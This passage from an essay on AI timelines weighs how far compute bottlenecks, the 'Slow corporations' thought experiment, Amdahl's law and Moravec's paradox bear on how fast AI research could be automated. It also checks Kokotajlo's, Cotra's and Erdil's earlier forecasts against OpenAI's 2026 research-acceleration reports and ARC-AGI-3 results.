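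That is nearly double the highest figure in the table for thirty times the labour. Either labour can replace compute far more easily than any of those values of ρ imply, or the researchers were too optimistic. Erdil suspects intuitions like theirs are unreliable, because nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has 30 times less compute. A researcher who imagines having fewer chips may forget how much they would still learn from other people's larger experiments. Besiroglu said that some AI companies give their training teams different amounts of compute, and that he would love to see the results. But he thought only very lopsided cases, which he considered rare, would show how well labour can replace compute.

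### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland reverse the question and ask how much progress would slow if researchers were slower, fewer and less able. Greenblatt is the main author, and Lifland helped with the writing. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute, measured in years of work by Nvidia's H100 chips.

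| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

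AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which its AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large in most respects, so he expects it to bring at least a tenfold speed-up, and his best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks that slow researchers would cripple a company but fast ones would barely help it has to explain why extra speed would stop mattering just at the human level. Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people running the same thought experiment, with human speed as their version of automation.

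The economists' formula shows how someone could reject the symmetry. At ρ = −0.2, cutting labour to a fiftieth makes progress about ten times slower, but multiplying it by 50 makes progress only about 4.9 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss the same effect with the example of a wheat farm, which suffers badly if it loses most of its water but gains little from a hundred times as much. A company that balances its spending between staff and chips may likewise lose a lot from having less labour and gain little from having more. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because companies can't hire people who think 50 times faster at any salary. Today's balance therefore does not show that more speed would be wasted. He also points out that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition model of 2012, so the useful range of compute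 is probably wide.

A better objection is that AI companies have tuned their methods to today's ratio of labour to compute. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee, against 2,500 at NormalCorp, and nobody has worked out how so few people could use so many chips in a week. Part of its poor performance would therefore come from being unprepared, and a company that had always worked this way would do better. AutomatedCorp's ratio would be unfamiliar too, but this would not add to its gains, although its researchers would have plenty of time to adapt. A tenfold loss at SlowCorp is therefore weaker evidence for a tenfold gain at AutomatedCorp. The comparison still makes it hard to believe that the speed and skill of researchers make little difference, but Greenblatt's 20-fold figure remains a guess.

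### Experiments near the frontier

A commenter on *Slow corporations* made a different objection to the argument from AlexNet, suggesting that the scarce input might be the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs. Companies have far more compute than in 2012, but their largest runs have grown too, so the number of such experiments has not risen along with compute.

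The distinction matters because a company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability without buying more chips. Forethought thinks this undermines the claim that an essential input stays fixed. But if progress depends only on near-frontier experiments, the gain disappears, because a company that uses 1% of its compute for each experiment can still run only a hundred of them.

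Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If the number of these experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection. It is weaker against Erdil's version, because compute kept growing throughout the decade, while an explosion driven by software alone would have to happen without that growth.

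Greenblatt answered, with low confidence, that an automated company could aim for a smaller model. It might plan a training run of about 10^25 operations, roughly a thousand times less than it could otherwise manage, which would leave enough compute for many experiments near that size. He estimated that the smaller run would set the company back by a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which it would make up in less than three months at his 20-fold speed-up.

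The commenter found this strategy plausible but doubted that small experiments always teach enough. The commenter asked whether researchers could have developed tool use and reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Such models might have been too weak to learn these skills, however many experiments anyone ran. Experimenting on smaller models works only if they are already capable enough for the next discovery to appear in them.

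### Concessions and Amdahl's law

The AI 2027 side does not treat an explosion as certain. Lifland has pointed out that many simulations from their forecasting model do not contain one. In 2026 the AI Futures Project also changed the model to account for the time it takes to retrain AIs, which slowed the projected takeoff. Many algorithmic improvements bring no benefit until a company trains a new AI with them, so faster research does not immediately speed up the AIs doing the research.

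When Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if AGI came in 2027, Besiroglu answered "Quite high". He reasoned that compute could not have grown very much by then, so software must have advanced a great deal. He did not say that AGI by 2027 or a software-only singularity was likely. Greenblatt and Lifland also think that an early arrival of AGI would be evidence of a fast takeoff. Someone who comes to expect AGI sooner should therefore also think an intelligence explosion more likely.

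Another exchange concerned *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an April 2025 post by the blogger snewman. Snewman argued that AI research includes many activities, such as collecting data and designing tests, and that some would be hard to automate. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a task that does not get faster limits how much faster the whole can get. If AI cannot speed up 1% of the work, progress can never go more than 100 times faster. AI 2027's multipliers rise from 5 for a superhuman coder to 25, 250 and then 2,000 for superintelligence.

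The multipliers matter so much because the underlying forecasts are long. AI 2027 estimated that, without AI help or extra compute, getting from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any person would take 19 years, and getting from there to superintelligence would take another 95. At 25 times the speed, the first step would take about nine months. If compute capped the speed-up at 5.7 times, the ceiling for ρ = −0.4, the first step would take more than three years and the second almost 17. Companies would add chips during that time, but the outcome would still be much closer to Erdil's scenario of growth across the whole economy than to AI 2027's scenario.

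Greenblatt replied that AI 2027's definitions already account for Amdahl's law, because they require a superhuman AI researcher to beat the best people at every part of the job, including any part that would otherwise hold up the rest. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, snewman accepted that this had been a misunderstanding and withdrew the point, but still found the highest multipliers hard to believe.

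Greenblatt thought that compute bottlenecks could be very important, but he guessed that better taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. The best employees of an AI company probably use compute about ten times as well as the median employee. An AI that was ahead of the best employees by twice that gap would use it 10 × 10 = 100 times as well as they do. This assumes that the benefits of greater skill continue at the same rate far beyond the human range, which Greenblatt thought reasonable because he saw no sign of them slowing within that range.

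The answer to the Amdahl's law objection also makes the milestones harder to reach, so snewman suggested that they might take longer to arrive. Greenblatt expected a superhuman AI researcher to be at least competitive with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Such an AI could do most remote jobs, so his view is close to Erdil's that automating AI research is not much easier than automating remote work in general.

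## Whether the skills AI lacks will hold back automation

If AI research is about as hard to automate as other remote work, the skills AI lacks could delay both, and Erdil expects they will. His argument starts from Moravec's paradox.

### What follows from Moravec's paradox

People use the paradox to support three different claims. The first is that AI lacks agency (here meaning carrying a plan through and adapting it along the way), common sense, and transfer (applying what was learned in one domain to a very different one with little new training). The second is that AI will be slow and expensive at these skills even once it has them. The third is that a researcher needs them as much as any other remote worker does. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, an AI might have common sense but cost more than a person, or lack it and still do most of a researcher's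 work.

In the 2023 dialogue that Habryka hosted, Erdil gave tic-tac-toe as an example of a skill AI lacked. GPT-4 reportedly could not play it, though the full solution may well have been in its training data. He expected the AI systems of 2033 to be very good at some things and to fail in bizarre ways at others. In AI research, they might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complicated code, or have poor intuitions about which directions were promising.

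Erdil thought ordinary engineering would gradually fix such flaws. Kokotajlo asked why that should take 30 years after 2030, rather than three or 300. Erdil replied that his median was essentially based on the odds at which he would bet by intuition, and that he saw a one-in-three chance of AGI taking more than 75 years. His list of flaws is a reason to expect some delay, but it gives no way to estimate how long.

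Erdil makes the claim about cost by comparing how fast computers and people do different tasks. Computers might be billions of times faster at arithmetic, but they are only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the work of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for writing researched reports. Reasoning models and agents have to generate a lot of intermediate text for each answer or action, which uses computing power.

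Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and machines have been doing some of these tasks for much longer than others. Computers have done arithmetic since the 1940s and have kept getting faster, while Deep Research was less than three months old when Erdil wrote. Machines would probably have the smallest advantage at the newest task even if the human brain had no special talent for it. This barely weakens Erdil's forecast, which is about how AI will perform when it first automates a job, but it suggests that a small advantage would soon grow.

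### Enough compute for everyone, or for a few

Erdil bases his comparison between AI chips and human brains on the claim about cost. He expects a dollar to buy about 3 × 10^20 operations in 20 years, so $10 trillion a year would buy 3 × 10^33. Dividing by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives his figure of 10^26 operations per second, compared with 8 × 10^24 for eight billion brains. All of Nvidia's data centre chips in late 2024 could do about 4 × 10^21 operations per second, as much as four million brains.

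Growing from 4 × 10^21 to 10^26 takes between 14 and 15 doublings, or one about every 16 months for 20 years. At that pace, AI chips would match all human brains after 11 doublings, around 2040. The remaining five years are a safety margin in case AI software is less efficient than the brain.

His argument supports a lower threshold than the one he uses. He reasons that AIs will need at least as much compute as the people who now do remote work, but he counts everyone's brain, including those of farmers and children. Suppose, for illustration, that half a billion people have jobs they could do remotely. Their brains would perform 5 × 10^23 operations per second in total. At the same growth rate, AI compute would reach that level in about nine and a half years, in 2034. AIs can also work around the clock, so fewer would be needed. But companies use many of their chips for training and experiments,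 which leaves fewer for running AI workers.

A commenter on the essay, probably Greenblatt, made a more important objection, that companies would not spread scarce compute evenly over the economy. They could already pay extra to run an AI more than ten times faster, and they would do this where speed is most valuable, such as AI research. By the time there was enough compute to automate everything, the AIs in those few areas would probably be far better than people.

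Erdil had anticipated part of this. He wrote that AI companies could already assign their AIs to the most valuable work, yet the industry's revenue of about $10,000 a year per H100 chip was roughly world output per person. He concluded that AI was not much more productive than a typical worker. The commenter answered that this figure mostly reflects the price of chips. Renting as much compute as Erdil assigns to a brain cost about $2 an hour, or $17,500 a year, while an American worker costs $7 to $100 an hour. Revenue per chip is a poor measure of what AI can do, because companies competing to sell AI services can't charge much more than their chips cost, however useful the service is, and customers get the rest of the value.

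Automating AI research alone would take much less compute than automating the whole economy. If each of the 200,000 researchers in the automated company that Greenblatt and Lifland imagined needed as much compute as a human brain, the company would need the compute of 200,000 brains.

| Speed of 200,000 AI researchers | Operations per second | Share of Nvidia's late-2024 stock |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 2 × 10^20 | 5% |
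| 5 times human speed | 10^21 | 25% |
| 50 times human speed | 10^22 | 250% |

At 50 times human speed they would need about ten million H100 chips, as many as the imaginary company has for its experiments. So Erdil's assumption about cost would make AI 2027's fastest researchers very hard for any one company to run, but it would hardly delay slower ones. The assumption is a much better argument against automating all remote work soon than against automating AI research soon.

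### Doing research without the missing skills

Kokotajlo told Erdil in 2023 that the deficiencies Erdil had listed were all real, but would rapidly diminish over the next few years and weren't strong blockers anyway. He argued that even an AI with no research taste could speed up research substantially by doing the engineering and the tedious work around it. He also thought AI agents could make mistakes and still make progress, as long as they noticed and recovered from enough of them.

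He also doubted that companies would need vast amounts of training on long tasks. He guessed that after 100 trillion short training examples, 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each (about 12 days) might be enough. When Cotra described the first AGI they were both imagining as "pretty janky", he took this as support for his view, because it left a lot of room for improvement.

The claim that the deficiencies aren't blockers supports only a modest speed-up. Kokotajlo's later estimate of a 25-fold speed-up from fully automated research relied on AIs having good research taste, so the deficiencies would have to diminish for research to speed up that much.

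Cotra instead thought AI could automate AI research without human-like transfer, which she leaned slightly against AI achieving within the decade. Humans show this kind of transfer when they run companies with brains that evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah. She expected the AI that replaces an OpenAI engineer to be more like a grizzly bear, which is born with an instinct for catching salmon. Training would give the AI instincts for coding, but it would not quickly learn to hunt antelope if someone gave it a body.

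She thought people overestimated how much language models learned from examples in a prompt. GPT-3 could translate a sentence into French after seeing a few translations, but it already knew both languages and had only learned from the examples that its task was to translate. Developers could partly make up for this limitation by having an AI write down its lessons in an external memory.

Kokotajlo agreed that the first AI engineers would probably be specialists of this kind, and thought companies could put them to work fairly quickly. Cotra expected "a bunch of awkward gaps" that might take bigger models or a lot of extra work to fill, so she found Erdil's slower scenario plausible. Her position is easier to defend than Kokotajlo's because it doesn't need the missing skill to arrive in time. But it leaves more to do after AI research is automated, since specialists would need new training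 for each of the other jobs. She thought this would take only a few years.

Lifland conceded more in a comment on Erdil's essay, where he basically agreed that AI research is not fundamentally much easier to automate than other remote work. He expects AI research to be automated first because AI companies will try to automate it first and have more data and expertise in it than in other fields. Both reasons are plausible, but they concern the order in which jobs are automated and would hold equally well if AI research were automated in 2028 or in 2045. The data advantage may also shrink as companies like Erdil's build simulated workplaces to train AI for other jobs.

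### What happens at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents had become so good at troubleshooting that one team stopped holding its sessions for helping researchers with failed experiments.

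This is the kind of help Kokotajlo had in mind. But people still set the research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks where agents succeeded, someone had to intervene at least once. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured where agents do well and badly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied greatly by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs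 and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Success rates that double or nearly triple in seven months support Kokotajlo's prediction that the deficiencies would diminish quickly. But the rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to give agents. Researchers may avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail, which inflates the rates, and they may assign harder tasks as agents improve, which hides some of the progress.

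Agents' current performance levels fit Erdil's view better. The best public models complete METR's 27-hour tasks half the time, but those tasks have checkable answers. Agents succeeded on less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in real requests from OpenAI's researchers. The two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, but we should expect a gap this large if real research is as messy as Erdil says. The cost of agents also supports him somewhat. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 of AI a day. The low score on one kind of coding looks like one of Cotra's awkward gaps, since coding is the skill that AI companies have trained hardest.

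### An unfamiliar game

Cotra suggested a way to test whether an AI can transfer skills beyond what it was narrowly trained on. Developers would train an AI to pick up new video games, using only platformers, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, and then give it a first-person shooter. She asked Erdil how he would react if, in 2025, such an AI played decently after the equivalent of an hour's practice. He said he would probably move substantially towards her view. Her median timeline was 27 years shorter than his.

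Nobody seems to have run exactly this test. The closest is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal. To score 100%, a player must finish every level in no more moves than a baseline set by people seeing the game for the first time.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best verified score for a frontier model on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% at the benchmark's launch to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when it also kept its earlier reasoning. It used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

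Part of the earlier weakness came from poor memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let an older model, GPT-5.6, retain its reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues scored about 99% on the public games without retraining existing models. They had the models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened in the game. Cotra had expected developers to make up for weak learning with this sort of external help.

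This is strong evidence that AI can now learn unfamiliar rules about as efficiently as people, but weaker evidence of transfer between distant domains. A first-person shooter requires fast perception and movement, the skills that Moravec's paradox is about, while a turn-based puzzle allows unlimited time to think. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on many similar puzzles, since the format had been public for months. Cotra said that someone with Erdil's views should care a lot about how a game-playing AI was trained. Erdil does not appear to have said whether these results would change his mind.

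They also complicate his claim that agents get more expensive as they take on harder work. Using only its own notes, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The test cost about $48,000 at medium effort and $26,000 at maximum effort, because Astra needed fewer moves when it reasoned more.

### Kokotajlo's six stages

Near the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in six stages and asked how likely AGI by 2027 would seem after each. Row 0 gives the starting probabilities.

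| Stage | Planned date | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Early 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 reads screens and uses a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | Mid to late 2024 | It becomes a general assistant that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | Early 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
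| 4 | Mid to late 2025 | Millions treat AI as a coworker, it keeps learning from their tasks, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | Early 2026 | AI does basically all the research work at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Mid to late 2026 | Superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil warned that the stages were too vague to tell whether they had happened, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had written them hastily. Judged roughly, the first three have happened, mostly later than predicted. In early 2025 Cotra wrote that agents were still useless to her, though they had improved on programming tasks almost twice as fast as she expected. Kokotajlo replied that he had long expected widely useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence. AI clearly met the third stage's games test by September 2026, and probably earlier on easier games.

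Stage four has partly happened. Kokotajlo estimated in summer 2026 that AI made software engineers twice as fast, though Greenblatt's figure for all AI research labour was 1.7 times. In the scenario, a model also keeps learning new skills from its customers' tasks without levelling off, but OpenAI's September report describes nothing like that. Stage five has not happened, because people at OpenAI still direct the research and often have to step in. Superintelligence has not arrived either, although in the scenario it exists by the end of September 2026.

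If stage four counts as reached in summer 2026, it took about 32 months instead of 21, so events moved at roughly two-thirds of the planned speed. The percentages in the table assume that each stage came on time, which would have left a little over two years between stage four and the end of 2027. If the same interval is counted from summer 2026, Kokotajlo's 90% would now apply to AGI by about the end of 2028. Yet he gives only a 50% chance that AI will reach a much weaker milestone, an automated coder, by about mid-2028. Either he doesn't regard stage four as complete, or he now thinks it is a weaker sign of AGI than he did in 2023.

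In the table, Erdil's probability jumps from 30% to 95% at stage five. This surprised Cotra, who took the stage to mean that AIs did the research while people managed them. Erdil took it to mean that an AI could do basically all the work of running an AI company, which he thought would almost certainly require AGI. He said that if the AI could do only the research, his probability would be far below 95% and might be no higher than at stage four. He didn't expect AI to automate only the research. If it did, that would count against his view that a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as other remote work, but by his own account it might not shorten his timeline for the rest.
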